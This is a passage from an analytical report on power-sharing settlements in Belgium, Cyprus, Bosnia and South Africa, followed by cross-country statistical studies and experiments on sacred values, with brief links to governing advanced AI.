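As in Northern Ireland, this reduced the pressure to end a deadlock. In late November 2011, when Belgium's borrowing costs were rising and Standard & Poor's cut its credit rating, the parties agreed on a budget within about a day and formed a government less than two weeks later. The arrangement worked less well in Brussels, because the missing government was the regional one, and the region's debt grew while nobody had the authority to make large cuts.

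### Other explanations for peace

These institutions can't fully explain Belgium's peace, because it predates them. Before 1970 the language conflict produced riots and toppled governments, but neither side had an army, and there was no recent civil war to avenge. *Rectifying and Reinforcing* (Gál, 2021) distinguishes settlements that evolved gradually, like Belgium's, from those that followed a war. The alarm bell has never been tested against a group that could take up arms after losing a vote.

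For a long time, governments also bought agreement by matching a project in one region with spending in the other, whether or not the other needed it. This contributed to a public debt of more than 130% of national income by 1993, after which governments had much less money to hand out.

Cross-cutting ties are another explanation for Belgium's calm. In *Consociationalism in the Low Countries*, Andeweg discusses the sociologist Luc Huyse's argument that Belgian organizations took part in more than one conflict. Socialists could side with Christian trade unions over wages and with liberals against the church, so opponents on one issue could be allies on another. Andeweg also questions whether wise leaders were responding to a real danger, since many of the rival organizations grew up only after the first power-sharing deals. Cross-cutting ties explain the calm of the 1950s better than today's,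 because religion and class have weakened as political divisions and language has become more important.

Brussels may matter more now, because neither side could easily leave Belgium and keep the city. It is mostly French-speaking, but it lies inside Flanders and serves as the Flemish capital.

The effect of the institutions is easiest to see in the BHV dispute. Flemish parties had a court ruling in their favor and enough seats to win, but outvoting the French speakers would have seemed an unprecedented rupture, according to Trend's *Belgian government on hold as crisis talks could last till Thursday*. Delay procedures gave this reluctance time to affect the outcome. The double-majority rule also meant that Flemish parties would need French-speaking votes for any later state reform, so they had more reason to hold back than a majority that wanted nothing further from the minority.

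## Cyprus, Bosnia and South Africa: collapse, outside enforcement and an expiry date

Belgium added its safeguards gradually, and neither language group had an army. Cyprus became independent in 1960 with a full set of quotas and vetoes for its two communities, both of which had armed factions. Their joint government lasted just over three years.

### Cyprus: the breakdown of 1963

Greece and Turkey settled the main terms of Cyprus's independence in Zurich in 1959, and Britain, the colonial power, accepted them. Cypriot leaders had little chance to change them. Most Greek Cypriots had wanted union with Greece, and many Turkish Cypriots had wanted to partition the island. The constitution ruled out both and gave Turkish Cypriots, the smaller community, a share of power far larger than their share of the population.

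| | Greek Cypriots | Turkish Cypriots |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 77% | 18% |
| Ministers | 7 | 3 |
| Seats in parliament | 35 | 15 |
| Civil service posts | 70% | 30% |
| Planned army | 60% | 40% |

The Greek Cypriot president and the Turkish Cypriot vice-president could each veto decisions on foreign policy, defense and security. Tax laws needed separate majorities among the Greek and Turkish deputies who voted. If everyone voted, eight Turkish Cypriots could defeat a tax that the other 42 deputies supported.

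Cyprus's colonial tax laws were about to expire, so a veto could leave the state without revenue rather than protect the status quo, as vetoes usually do. In 1961 Turkish Cypriot deputies used their votes on taxes and the budget to demand the promised civil service posts and separate town councils. Greek Cypriot deputies refused, so the republic had no agreed income tax law, and each community's own chamber taxed its members instead.

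The army was never formed either. The vice-president, Fazıl Küçük, vetoed a plan to mix the two communities within units, and President Makarios then declined to create an army. Both communities built up secret militias. In April 1963 the constitutional court, which had a neutral German president, ruled against both sides in the dispute over town councils. The government did not carry out the ruling, and the court's president resigned within weeks.

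On November 30, 1963, Makarios proposed thirteen amendments. They would have abolished the two leaders' vetoes and the separate majorities, merged the town councils, and cut the quotas to match population. Some of these changes would have made the state easier to run, but together they would have left Turkish Cypriots with no way to stop the majority. The constitution also banned any change to its basic articles, so even a modest correction would have been unlawful.

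Turkey rejected the proposals on December 16. Five days later a police check in Nicosia ended in a shooting that killed two Turkish Cypriots, and fighting spread. By the following August it had killed more than 500 people, most of them Turkish Cypriots, and about 25,000 Turkish Cypriots had fled their homes. Turkish Cypriot ministers and deputies left the government. They say Greek Cypriots forced them out, but Greek Cypriots say the ministers and deputies chose to leave. In 1974 a coup backed by Greece's military rulers led to a Turkish invasion, and the island has remained divided.

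The vetoes were only one cause of the collapse in Cyprus. *Minority Vetoes in Consociational Legislatures* (Haymond, 2020) argues that no veto design will do much good unless the groups are at least minimally willing to share power. Many leaders in Cyprus saw the constitution as a step toward union or partition. The three guarantors, Britain, Greece and Turkey, didn't make up for this, since Greece and Turkey were patrons of the rival communities. But the rules made matters worse by letting each side stop the state's basic work while giving neither a lawful way to revise the bargain.

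### Bosnia's two vetoes

The Dayton Agreement of 1995 ended a war in Bosnia and Herzegovina that had killed about 100,000 people. The agreement divided the country into two largely self-governing "entities", the mainly Serb Republika Srpska and the mainly Bosniak and Croat Federation. Bosniaks, who are mostly Muslim, are about half of the population. The central parliament has one veto based on territory and another based on ethnicity.

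| | Entity voting | Vital national interest veto |
|---|---|---|
| Main setting | House of Representatives, 42 members | House of Peoples, 15 members |
| Who can block | 10 of the 14 members from Republika Srpska, or 19 of the 28 from the Federation | 3 of the 5 Bosniak, Croat or Serb delegates |
| Court review | No | Yes |
| Recorded use | 50 rejections by Republika Srpska's members, 2006–2010 | 17 up to March 2020: 15 Bosniak, 2 Croat |

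Members can use entity voting without claiming that any interest is at stake. The vital interest veto begins when three delegates from one people declare that a bill threatens their people. The bill then needs a majority in each of the three ethnic groups of delegates. If another group objects to the declaration, a commission of one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb has five days to find a solution. If it fails, the case goes to the Constitutional Court.

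The constitution limits the court to checking whether the delegates followed the procedure. Since 2004, however, the judges have also asked whether the bill involves a vital interest and whether it would harm that interest, as Herenda explains. If either answer is no, an ordinary majority can pass the bill. The court has refused to draw up a complete list of vital interests, and when delegates fail to name the interest they are defending, the judges have identified it themselves. Northern Ireland has no equivalent check on its petition of concern.

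The commission failed in every case Herenda found, and the court had to decide. The commission's three members come from the groups that have just disagreed, and the group that used the veto gains nothing by changing its mind.

Bosniaks, the largest of the three peoples, have used the ethnic veto most, and Serbs have not used it at all. Serbs have less need of it because their representatives can block bills through entity voting without having to persuade a judge. Between 2006 and 2010 they did so 50 times, while parliament passed 175 laws. Croats can't do the same because they share the Federation with many more Bosniaks. But the cabinet can't meet unless at least one minister from each people attends, so Croat ministers can stop a bill before it reaches parliament.

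These counts probably understate the effect of both vetoes. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, observed in 2005 that politicians didn't put a bill to a vote if they expected a veto. It is also hard to tell how much the court's review discourages abuse, because groups can avoid the judges by blocking decisions in other ways.

### The High Representative

Bosnia also has an international official, the High Representative, who can overrule all of these bodies. The Peace Implementation Council, a group of countries and organizations, appoints the High Representative to oversee the Dayton settlement. At a conference in Bonn in December 1997, the council endorsed the official's power to impose laws and dismiss elected politicians. In 1998 Carlos Westendorp, then High Representative, imposed a national flag and car licence plates that don't reveal which entity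 a driver comes from. A later High Representative, Paddy Ashdown, removed about 60 Bosnian Serb officials on one day in 2004.

Defenders of these powers argue that Bosnia would otherwise have lacked some of the basic institutions of a state. Critics reply that politicians have no reason to make unpopular concessions if a foreigner will make the decision for them. Both can be right. Suppose a law is worth 5 to each of two rival leaders, but each would lose support worth 3 by conceding in public to get it. If nobody else can pass the law, each gains 2 by compromising. Now suppose that after a deadlock an outsider imposes the law with probability *p*, and neither leader loses support. Deadlock is then worth 5*p* to each leader, so they will prefer it if *p* is above 40%. But if each would lose support worth 6 by conceding, they would never agree by themselves, and only the outsider could pass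 the law.

Bosnia's experience after 2006 suggests that the second situation was common. High Representatives used their powers much less from that year. If dependence on them had been the main obstacle to compromise, this should have encouraged it, but Republika Srpska's members rejected the 50 bills mentioned above. The evidence isn't conclusive, because politicians may have expected the outsiders to step in again, and a decade of imposed laws had given them little practice at making deals.

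### Republika Srpska and the missing envoy

In 2023 Republika Srpska's president, Milorad Dodik, signed laws that the High Representative, Christian Schmidt, had already annulled. The laws were meant to stop the entity from applying Constitutional Court rulings or publishing the High Representative's decisions. In 2025 a Bosnian court convicted Dodik of defying Schmidt and banned him from office for six years. He lost the presidency but kept control of his party, the SNSD. Euronews' *Serb nationalist Milorad Dodik credits 'vast majority' to Trump, Putin* (2026) reports that after the general election of October 4, 2026, he claimed the party had won a "vast majority" and thanked Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin. Sarajevo Times' *SNSD achieved a Convincing Victory* (2026) also reported a clear win for the party within Republika Srpska.

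By then Schmidt had gone. He resigned in June under pressure from the Trump administration, according to Glas Slavonije's *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a produžilo mandat EUFOR-u, većina poduprla OHR* (2026), and an American diplomat, Louis Crishock, took over temporarily. The post still had no permanent holder at the end of October, according to DTT-NET's *Bosnia still without high representative amid USA and EU dispute* (2026). In EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026), the European Union told the UN Security Council that it wants an EU citizen in the job.

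Russia wants to close the office. It argues that Dayton does not provide for an acting High Representative and that the Security Council must approve any appointment, according to Federalna's *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a danas o BiH* (2026). Crishock warned in an October report to the UN that Republika Srpska was bypassing state institutions and setting up parallel ones, which amounted to gradual separation in practice (summarized in Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Izvještaj Ureda visokog predstavnika u BiH*).

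Republika Srpska's leaders say they want to return to the literal text of the Dayton agreement, which does not mention the powers endorsed at Bonn. *Kucnuo čas za skidanje bonskih okova* (Kulaga Simić, 2026) reported that in late November their government was still campaigning abroad against decisions imposed by High Representatives.

The dispute shows that when several powers act as the outside guarantor, they have to share power too, and can become as deadlocked as the country they supervise. Šajinović (2026) points out in *OHR ostao bez prvog čovjeka, ali pravi problem je mnogo veći* that a new High Representative would have little real power without joint American and European support. The mandate of the foreign troops in Bosnia is more secure for now. On October 30 the Security Council unanimously renewed it for the EU-led force for twelve months, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council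 renews authorization of EU-led stabilization force* (2026). But the council must vote again every year, and Russia could veto the renewal.

### South Africa's five-year guarantee

South Africa's negotiators agreed in 1993 that compulsory power-sharing would end in 1999. Joe Slovo, a Communist leader allied with the African National Congress (ANC), had proposed such a sunset clause the year before. The ANC expected to win any free election. The National Party, which had created apartheid, still controlled the army and the civil service, and it wanted a permanent share of power. A fixed period of power-sharing gave the party some security without giving the white minority a lasting veto.

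Under the interim constitution, a party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could claim a proportional share of cabinet posts, and one with at least 80 could name a deputy president. In the April 1994 election, the ANC won 252 seats, the National Party 82, and the mainly Zulu Inkatha Freedom Party 43. The ANC took eighteen ministries, the National Party six and Inkatha three. F. W. de Klerk, the last president under apartheid, became one of two deputy presidents because his party had cleared the 80-seat threshold by two seats.

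The smaller parties had cabinet seats but no veto, so the ANC could outvote them, although the interim constitution called for the cabinet to seek consensus. The National Party announced its withdrawal on May 9, 1996, the day after the elected Constitutional Assembly adopted a permanent constitution that did not extend compulsory power-sharing beyond 1999. De Klerk said the country needed a strong opposition and that his party's influence in government had been shrinking. The government carried on without the National Party, which could not have happened at Stormont. Inkatha stayed until compulsory power-sharing expired, and then remained in the cabinet by invitation until 2004.

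Majority rule came with limits. The parties had agreed in advance on 34 principles that the permanent constitution had to follow, and a new Constitutional Court had to certify that it complied. The court rejected the first version in September 1996, and the assembly revised it. The final text protects property, language, culture and religion, and the courts can strike down laws that violate these rights. The next section examines the record of such constraining institutions across many countries.

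### Why the coalition ended peacefully

When the coalition began, political violence had killed roughly 14,000 people in South Africa since 1990, and some white generals had considered armed resistance. By 1996, the new government commanded an army that combined the old forces with former guerrillas. White South Africans had no large territory of their own to retreat to. Civil servants had guarantees for their jobs and pensions, and members of the security forces could apply for amnesty if they confessed to political crimes.

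The National Party was also giving up very little. It had used its strongest bargaining position, before the 1994 election, to obtain lasting legal protections, and the courts and property rights remained after its cabinet posts were gone. Turkish Cypriots would have had much less left if they had accepted Makarios's amendments.

The agreement also specified that if nobody negotiated anything new before the expiry date, the majority would govern under the permanent constitution. Forethought's draft treaty for an AI project sets a deadline but no such default. South Africa's default favored the stronger party, so that party had no reason to resist it. A sunset clause that required the strongest party to give up power would be a harder test.

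White South Africans also had an economic protection that a minority might lack in a world with advanced AI. They owned most of the country's wealth and had many of its scarce skills, so driving them out would have badly hurt the new government. A majority whose AI systems could do all the necessary work would lose far less by breaking its promises to a minority. Courts would then have to provide the protection that came partly from economic dependence in South Africa.

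### People who belong to no recognized group

South Africa's thresholds applied to parties and did not require anyone to register by race, while Cyprus and Bosnia reserved offices for named communities. In Cyprus, small groups such as Armenians and Maronites had to join either the Greek or the Turkish community, and they chose the Greek one. In Bosnia, only a Bosniak, a Croat or a Serb can stand for the three-member presidency or sit in the House of Peoples.

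Two Bosnians, Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, challenged this rule at the European Court of Human Rights. In *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009), the court accepted that the exclusion was originally meant to restore peace. But it held that continuing the exclusion was discrimination, because the country had made progress since the war and there were ways to share power without shutting out everyone else. In 2014 it reached the same conclusion about Azra Zornić, who refused to declare an ethnicity and called herself simply a citizen of Bosnia. The constitution still contained the rule more than a decade after the first judgment.

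*Political marginalization of “Others” in consociational regimes* (Stojanović, 2018) examines six places that give named groups a share of power and compares the position of people who belong to none of those groups.

| | Main groups | Who must choose a group | Position of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Dutch and French speakers | Members of parliament | German speakers have one seat in the Senate |
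| Bosnia | Bosniaks, Croats, Serbs | Candidates for some offices | No access to the presidency or House of Peoples |
| Burundi | Hutu, Tutsi | Candidates | The small Twa minority has reserved seats; others have none |
| Lebanon | Maronites, Sunnis, Shiites | Voters and candidates | Smaller sects have seats; people outside the sects have none |
| Northern Ireland | Unionists, nationalists | Assembly members | Their votes count for less on key decisions |
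| South Tyrol (Italy) | German, Italian and Ladin speakers | Candidates | Must affiliate with a group to stand |

The number of people affected can look small. Bosnia's 2013 census counted 130,054 people outside the three main peoples, or 3.7% of the population. They can hold many other offices, and a Jewish politician was foreign minister from 2006 to 2010. Defenders of power-sharing therefore argue that courts shouldn't endanger a peace settlement to correct a limited injustice. But official categories can hide how many people reject them. In a 2014 survey in Northern Ireland, 40% of respondents said they were neither unionist nor nationalist, yet only 12% of the Assembly members elected in 2017 registered as "other". The rule that reduces Alliance's voting power also gives voters a reason to choose a unionist or nationalist party.

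A settlement that assigned people to value blocs would probably leave out more people than these ethnic systems do, since many don't hold to a single moral theory. It would also invite false declarations, because moral convictions are even harder to check than ancestry. In Burundi, some Hutu candidates have run as Tutsi to benefit from the Tutsi quota, and nobody could punish them even though their neighbors knew the truth.

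South Tyrol has a partial remedy. Since the 1991 census, residents have been able to affiliate with a language group for official purposes without claiming to belong to it. To discourage opportunists, a declaration takes effect only after 18 months. People can change it after five years, but must then wait two years for the change to take effect. Similar delays would make it harder to switch moral blocs just before an important vote, though they would also penalize people who had sincerely changed their minds.

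Lijphart prefers to let groups define themselves through elections, as South Africa did. This leaves nobody without a category but gives small groups no guarantee. The Freedom Front, which wanted a separate state for Afrikaners, won nine seats in 1994 and had no right to a cabinet post. Haymond notes that groups coming out of a war may trust a veto only if the agreement names them. A moral minority with 2% of the vote would have the same reason to insist on being named, and every group that succeeded would make the list harder to change.

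## Statistical comparisons across countries

Some of the broadest comparisons across countries suggest that limits on rulers do more for peace than guaranteed posts in government. Courts are one such limit, and they still protected white South Africans after the National Party left the cabinet. Gates, Graham and colleagues (2016), in *Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace*, studied where civil wars broke out or started again. They found that institutions that constrained rulers made war less likely, but rules that gave groups a place in central government or handed powers to regions did not.

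Their explanation is that a reserved ministry mainly helps a group's leaders, while a court that stops the police from abusing a minority also protects its ordinary members, who then have less reason to join a rebellion.

### Democratic survival

Graham, Miller and Strøm (2017), in *Safeguarding Democracy*, tested which of the 19 rules described in the first section help a democracy last. Their sample covers the world's democracies from 1975 to 2015, a period in which 37 broke down. They used the rules each country had in force in a given year to predict whether it would still be a democracy five years later, controlling for its wealth, ethnic divisions, dependence on oil and earlier breakdowns. The five-year gap makes it less likely that they mistook a reform adopted in a crisis for the cause of the collapse that followed.

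| Type of rule | All democracies | Democracies within ten years of a civil war |
|---|---|---|
| Constraining | Survival rises from 95.1% to 97.5% | +20.9% |
| Inclusive | No significant effect | +8.3% |
| Dispersive | No significant effect | −19.7% |

The middle column shows the effect of raising constraints by one standard deviation (a typical difference between countries), which roughly halves the risk of breakdown. If constraints had no connection with survival, an association this strong would turn up by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. The right-hand column compares a country near the bottom of each scale (the 10th percentile) with one near the top (the 90th).

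All three post-war effects are statistically significant, but they rest on much less evidence. Post-war democracies account for only 9.2% of the yearly observations, from 31 separate periods of democracy. Only two of the periods with above-average inclusion ended in breakdown, Lebanon in 1976 and Pakistan in 1999, so a few more failures could have changed the result. In countries with no current or recent civil war, inclusive rules were associated with worse democratic survival. Guaranteed seats seem to help most when groups have good reason to fear one another.

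The three types of rule also guard against different dangers. Constraints were associated with fewer military coups and fewer breakdowns through violent protest. Inclusion made elected leaders less likely to seize extra power. Dispersion was associated with fewer coups but more breakdowns through renewed civil war.

Perhaps countries where groups already trust one another set up independent courts, and would have stayed democratic without them. Graham and colleagues tried to rule this out by controlling for civil liberties and by repeating the test on ten sets of fragile countries, including the poorest, the newest democracies and those with a history of ethnic war. Constraints helped in all ten sets, but strong legislatures made no difference, which suggests that adding veto players is a poor substitute for courts and civilian control of the army. These safeguards work only if judges and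 officers will defy a ruler who breaks the rules.

### Formal rules and actual inclusion

Governments often ignore the formal rules that these studies measure. *Power Sharing* (Bormann, Cederman and colleagues, 2019) cites a finding that the parties to peace agreements carried out about 75% of their promises to share political power, 55% of those on territory and 34.5% of those on the armed forces. Governments also share power when no law requires it. The Swiss constitution, for example, doesn't prescribe the country's grand coalitions. Wimmer (2012) concluded from worldwide data that neither federalism nor any particular electoral system prevents civil war, and that the risk depends on which groups actually hold power.

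Bormann and colleagues therefore measured law and practice separately. Their data cover 4,104 country-years between 1975 and 2009, all from countries where ethnicity matters in national politics. They measured law by the inclusive and dispersive rules from the same set of 19, and practice by the share of ethnic groups with real representation in the national executive, which they counted as zero if one group governed alone. They estimated how much the rules increased actual inclusion, and how much rules and inclusion each affected the outbreak of ethnic conflicts that killed at least 25 people in a year.

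They expected including a group in government to have two opposite effects. A group with its own ministers has less reason to rebel. But partners in government also have soldiers and offices, and each may fear that another will use them to take over, which is the commitment problem again. Their main example of partners who ended up fighting is Lebanon, where war broke out in 1975.

| Type of conflict | Estimated effect of inclusion | Standard error |
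|---|---|---|
| All ethnic conflict | −0.023 | 0.134 |
| Government against an excluded group | −0.618 | 0.222 |
| Among partners in government | +1.138 | 0.344 |

These estimates are on the statistical model's own scale and aren't probabilities. By the usual convention, an estimate is significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. The data therefore support both expected effects, which cancel out when all ethnic conflicts are counted together. Formal inclusive rules clearly increased actual inclusion, and had no detectable effect on conflict except through actual inclusion.

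The evidence is thin, with only 15 conflicts among partners and 35 involving excluded groups. The size of the effects is also unclear, because the article's text gives average changes of about 0.02 percentage points a year, but its graph plots them on a scale that goes up to one percentage point.

A more serious difficulty is that bringing more groups into government leaves fewer outsiders to rebel and adds partners who can fight each other. Rebellion by outsiders would therefore fall and conflict between partners would rise even if a place in government changed nobody's behavior, and the total amount of conflict would stay the same, much as it does here. To learn whether inclusion makes a group more peaceful, researchers have to follow individual groups.

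### The selection problem

Tracking individual groups is not enough if governments choose their partners with the risk of war in mind. Suppose there are 100 dangerous groups, each with a 10% chance of rebelling if excluded from power, and 100 calm ones, each with a 1% chance. Suppose also that sharing power halves each group's risk, and that the government mostly includes the groups it fears.

| | Included in government | Excluded |
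|---|---|---|
| Dangerous groups | 80, each with a 5% risk | 20, each with a 10% risk |
| Calm groups | 20, each with a 0.5% risk | 80, each with a 1% risk |
| Average risk | 4.1% | 2.8% |

In a simple comparison, sharing power would appear to make war more likely, although it halves the risk for every group. The bias can also make sharing power look much more effective than it is. If the government excluded 80 of the dangerous groups and included 80 of the calm ones, the average risk would be 1.4% for included groups and 8.2% for excluded ones.

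Peace agreements raise the same problem. Mueller and Rauh (2023) point out that most power-sharing agreements come from countries with repeated violence, so a naive analysis will link the agreements to bloodshed. After trying to correct for this, they estimate in *Building Bridges to Peace* that 440 agreements made violence 8% less frequent and 18% less intense on average. For agreements that combined political power-sharing with provisions on courts and resources, the estimated reductions were 10% and 30%, and these seemed to grow with time.

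Studies limited to negotiated settlements also have almost no cases without power-sharing to use for comparison. Of 38 civil wars that ended in such settlements between 1945 and 1998, all but one led to some form of power-sharing.

Wucherpfennig, in *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War*, tackles the selection problem by modeling the government's choice. Let *p* be a group's chance of winning a fight for full control of the state, worth 1, and let *c* be what fighting would cost it. A share of power is worth *x*, but the group discounts this by Ω, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how credible the government's promise is. An excluded group fights if *p* > *c*. An included group fights only if

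*p* > *c* + Ω*x*

Suppose fighting costs each side 0.2, the share on offer is 0.4, and the group thinks the promise is worth half its face value. Groups with less than a 20% chance of winning never fight, so the government excludes them. Groups with more than a 40% chance fight even if offered a share, so the government excludes them too. Sharing prevents war only with groups whose chance is between 20% and 40%. If the promise were fully credible, the upper limit would rise to 60%, and the government could also make peace with the stronger groups between 40% and 60%.

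Wucherpfennig then estimated the government's choice and the group's response together. His data cover ethnic groups around the world from 1946 to 2017, with 29,734 yearly observations and 221 outbreaks of conflict. Being included in government made groups significantly less likely to fight, even those that had fought before. A conventional analysis of the same data understated this benefit by almost 20%. So governments do mostly include groups they have reason to fear, but the resulting bias in these data is moderate.

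This is better evidence that inclusion changes behavior, because it estimates what the same group would have done if the government had excluded it. A group can become less likely to fight when it joins a government, even if any fight it does start is with its partners. However, the correction is only as good as the model. Wucherpfennig measures a group's strength by its share of the population, considers one rival at a time, and counts a bloodless coup as peaceful power-sharing, which may make inclusion look safer than it is.

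### Colonial history

Another approach is to find groups that got into government for reasons unrelated to the danger they posed. Cederman, Hug and Wucherpfennig (2022), in *Endogenizing Governmental Power Sharing and Its Effect on Civil War*, look for such reasons in the different ways that empires ruled their colonies. They use these differences, which statisticians would call an instrument, to predict which ethnic groups held power at independence, and then test whether this predicted inclusion in government is associated with less war.

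They find that inclusion made groups in postcolonial states less likely to become involved in ethnic civil war. They also conclude that governments tend to co-opt potential rebels rather than exclude them, so simple comparisons understate the benefit of inclusion. An earlier study of this kind by Wucherpfennig and others covered 167 groups in former British and French colonies, but only at the time of decolonization.

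The method works only if colonial strategy affected which groups held power, was unrelated to how likely each group was to rebel later, and influenced later wars only through a group's place in government. Researchers can confirm the first assumption with data, but nobody can fully test the other two. If an empire put one group in office and also filled the colonial army with its members, that group's later record in war could reflect its weapons as much as its place in government.

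Other researchers have used colonial history to isolate the effects of different institutions. *Territorial Autonomy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Cederman, Hug and colleagues, 2015) estimates the effect of regional autonomy using the fact that France decentralized its colonies less than Britain did. Graham and colleagues use colonial history and inherited legal systems to estimate the effect of constraints. But if colonial rule shaped cabinets, regions and courts together, it is hard to credit the resulting peace to any one of them. Predicting outcomes for individual groups, as the 2022 study does, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The results also provide little evidence about countries that were never colonies.

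### Regional autonomy

Countries divided into ethnic regions seem to have a poor record. Graham and colleagues cite the political scientist Philip Roeder, who found that only four of the 11 ethnically defined federations in modern history were still unified in 2005. In Graham and colleagues' own data on countries that have experienced ethnic war, moving from low to high dispersion lowers a democracy's chance of surviving five years from 95.7% to 61.9%.

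Roeder's count is weaker evidence that autonomy causes breakup than it seems. Countries often adopt ethnic federalism because some regions already want to leave, so the selection problem applies here too. A country can also break up without going to war, as Czechoslovakia did in 1993. And some federations were dictatorships that shared little real power. Graham and colleagues leave open whether their result reflects ethnic federalism or the formal federalism that countries inherited from regimes like the Soviet Union.

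Studies of ethnic groups are more favorable. Cederman and colleagues examined groups around the world since the Second World War and found that autonomy helped prevent conflict where there had been none before. After a war, autonomy could still help if the group also had a share of central government, but on its own it might be "too little, too late". Bormann and colleagues found only weak effects. Dispersive rules gave more people regional autonomy, which slightly reduced ethnic conflict overall, but the effect on territorial conflict narrowly missed statistical significance.

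Autonomy may also replace one kind of violence with another. Juon (2025), in *Territorial Autonomy and the Trade-Off between Civil and Communal Violence*, followed each ethnic group within each region of every multi-ethnic country from 1989 to 2019. Groups fought the central government in 0.49% of yearly observations in regions with no autonomy, and in 0.17% in regions with some. The difference between these raw rates remained when Juon allowed for other influences, and it held even for groups that didn't control their region. But violence between ethnic groups within a region was more likely when the region had autonomy.

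Aceh, in Indonesia, shows how this can happen. Autonomy ended a long separatist war, but former rebels then monopolized the provincial government, and highland communities came to resent them. Juon finds that the danger is greatest when groups have unequal representation in the national government. A local minority favored by the national government may use violence to get it to intervene, while nothing stops a favored local majority from taking the land and jobs for itself.

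Plans to give each value system its own territory could carry the same risk. Juon's results suggest that dividing territory this way is safer when all the groups also have a fair share of a central government.

### Guarantees for named groups

Most of these studies measure very different kinds of inclusive rules on a single scale. Juon's dissertation, *Grievances, identity, and political opportunity* (2020), separates them using data on 180 countries since the Second World War. "Corporate" rules give quotas, vetoes or regions to named ethnic groups, as in Bosnia. "Liberal" rules name no groups and rely on devices such as low electoral thresholds for joining the government, as South Africa's did in 1994.

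Corporate rules reduced resentment among the groups they named and made those groups less likely to fight, but also provoked a violent backlash from other groups. Liberal rules encouraged governments to be more inclusive, but had no strong effect on resentment or conflict. Juon expected corporate rules to harden ethnic divisions and cause new conflict in the long run, but found only limited support for this.

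*The False Promise of Liberal Consociations* likewise argues that scholars have exaggerated both the advantages of open-ended rules and the drawbacks of rules that name specific groups. The choice is still awkward for moral communities. Their members may change their minds, which makes it harder to name fixed groups, but open-ended rules seem to do little to reassure a group that is already afraid.

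### Why the findings clash

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers measuring different things.

| Study | What it follows | What counts as sharing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and colleagues | Countries | Formal rules | Civil war |
| Graham and colleagues | Democracies | Formal rules | Breakdown of democracy |
| Bormann and colleagues | Countries | Formal rules and actual practice | Ethnic conflict |
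| Wucherpfennig | Ethnic groups | Actual practice | Ethnic conflict |
| Juon on autonomy | Groups within regions | Degree of regional autonomy | Rebellion and local violence |

Comparisons of how inclusive countries are depend heavily on whether they measure law or practice. Cyprus ranks above Switzerland on formal rules but below it in practice, because Cyprus's joint government has long existed only on paper. A weak result for formal inclusion therefore doesn't rule out a strong one for actual inclusion.

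Much of the dispute about autonomy arises because studies measure different outcomes. A coup can end a democracy without a civil war, and villagers can kill their neighbors without a coup or a civil war. Autonomy could therefore reduce rebellions while increasing local violence, and no single number would capture both effects.

Results also depend on whether a study compares countries or groups. In a study of countries, one new rebellion counts against the whole system, even if ten other groups in government have stayed peaceful. A study of groups records all eleven cases, but it may miss wider harms, such as an excluded group taking up arms because a neighboring group got a ministry.

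Even the finding that only constraints prevent war is less clear-cut than it appears. Bormann and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the 2016 study, describe that study as also finding that inclusive rules helped in countries that had recently been at war.

Constraints and inclusion may also depend on each other. Wucherpfennig measured the credibility of a government's promises by the limits on its leaders. Governments often shut out the strongest groups where those limits were weak, but such groups were almost certain to have a share of power where the limits were strong. A study that counts only formal rules would attribute the resulting peace to the constraints, although part of it may have come from including strong groups, which the constraints made safe.

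## Experiments and surveys on compromise between opposed groups

Experimenters can avoid the selection problem by assigning people to different deals or rules at random. If one set of people then reacts differently, the deal or rule is the likely cause. The drawback is that participants either play for a few dollars or give opinions about hypothetical deals.

### Payments and symbolic concessions

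Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, asked 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students for their opinions of hypothetical peace deals. Half of the students identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises in the deals. Ginges and colleagues counted a value as sacred to a participant who also said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify compromising it. By this test, the Land of Israel was sacred to 46% of the settlers. The right of return to former homes in Israel was sacred to roughly 80% of the refugees, and both that right and Jerusalem were sacred to 54% of the students.

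Each person saw one of three versions of a deal that included a Palestinian state alongside Israel. The first was the compromise alone, the second added a material benefit, and the third added a symbolic concession by the other side.

| Asked of | Compromise | Added payment | Added concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and absorbs no refugees | $1 billion a year for 100 years from the US | Palestinians give up any claim to their right of return |
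| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right of return | $1 billion a year for 100 years from the US and the EU | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | $1,000 a year per family for ten years from Israel | Israel formally renounces the West Bank, which it regards as its own by sacred right |

The concessions were meant to have no practical effect. Under the settlers' deal, for example, Israel would not absorb any refugees anyway, so Palestinians would give up only their claim.

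The payments made people who didn't regard the issue as sacred less angry and less supportive of violent opposition, as bargaining theory predicts, but made people with sacred values angrier and more supportive of violence. Symbolic concessions made people with sacred values less angry and less supportive of violence. Among the students, a concession by Israel roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust, so if half of a group would otherwise have reacted that way, about a third would with the concession. Among the settlers, a Palestinian concession cut the odds of strong support for violence by three-quarters. The concessions had these effects without seeming to make people more confident that the deal would work.

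The experiments can't rule out that people would accept a vastly larger payment, of the kind advanced AI might make possible. A billion dollars a year was only about $140 for each Israeli at the time. But those with sacred values had already said that no benefit would be enough, and another version of the settlers' deal, which offered a life free of war and terrorism, also backfired.

### What sacred values mean for moral trade

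These results limit moral trade more when one side pays the other than when both make moral concessions. In Ord's example of the vegetarian and the donor, each friend gives something up for the other's moral cause, much as the two sides do when they exchange symbolic concessions. Ord also counts it as moral trade when a campaigner pays a meat-eater to become vegetarian. That could work if the meat-eater only likes the taste, but offering money to someone who regards the matter as sacred could make a settlement harder. Fearon's side payments for things that can't be divided carry the same risk.

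When groups exchange concessions, a statement that calms one side may be a sacred loss for the other. Two of the deals addressed this directly. Settlers considered a deal in which Israel recognized the historic legitimacy of the right of return, and refugees considered one in which they recognized the Jewish people's historic right to Israel. Both groups were less hostile when the other side offered similar recognition in return. This doesn't show that they would accept the deals, and the study compared each deal only with other versions of it, not with having no deal.

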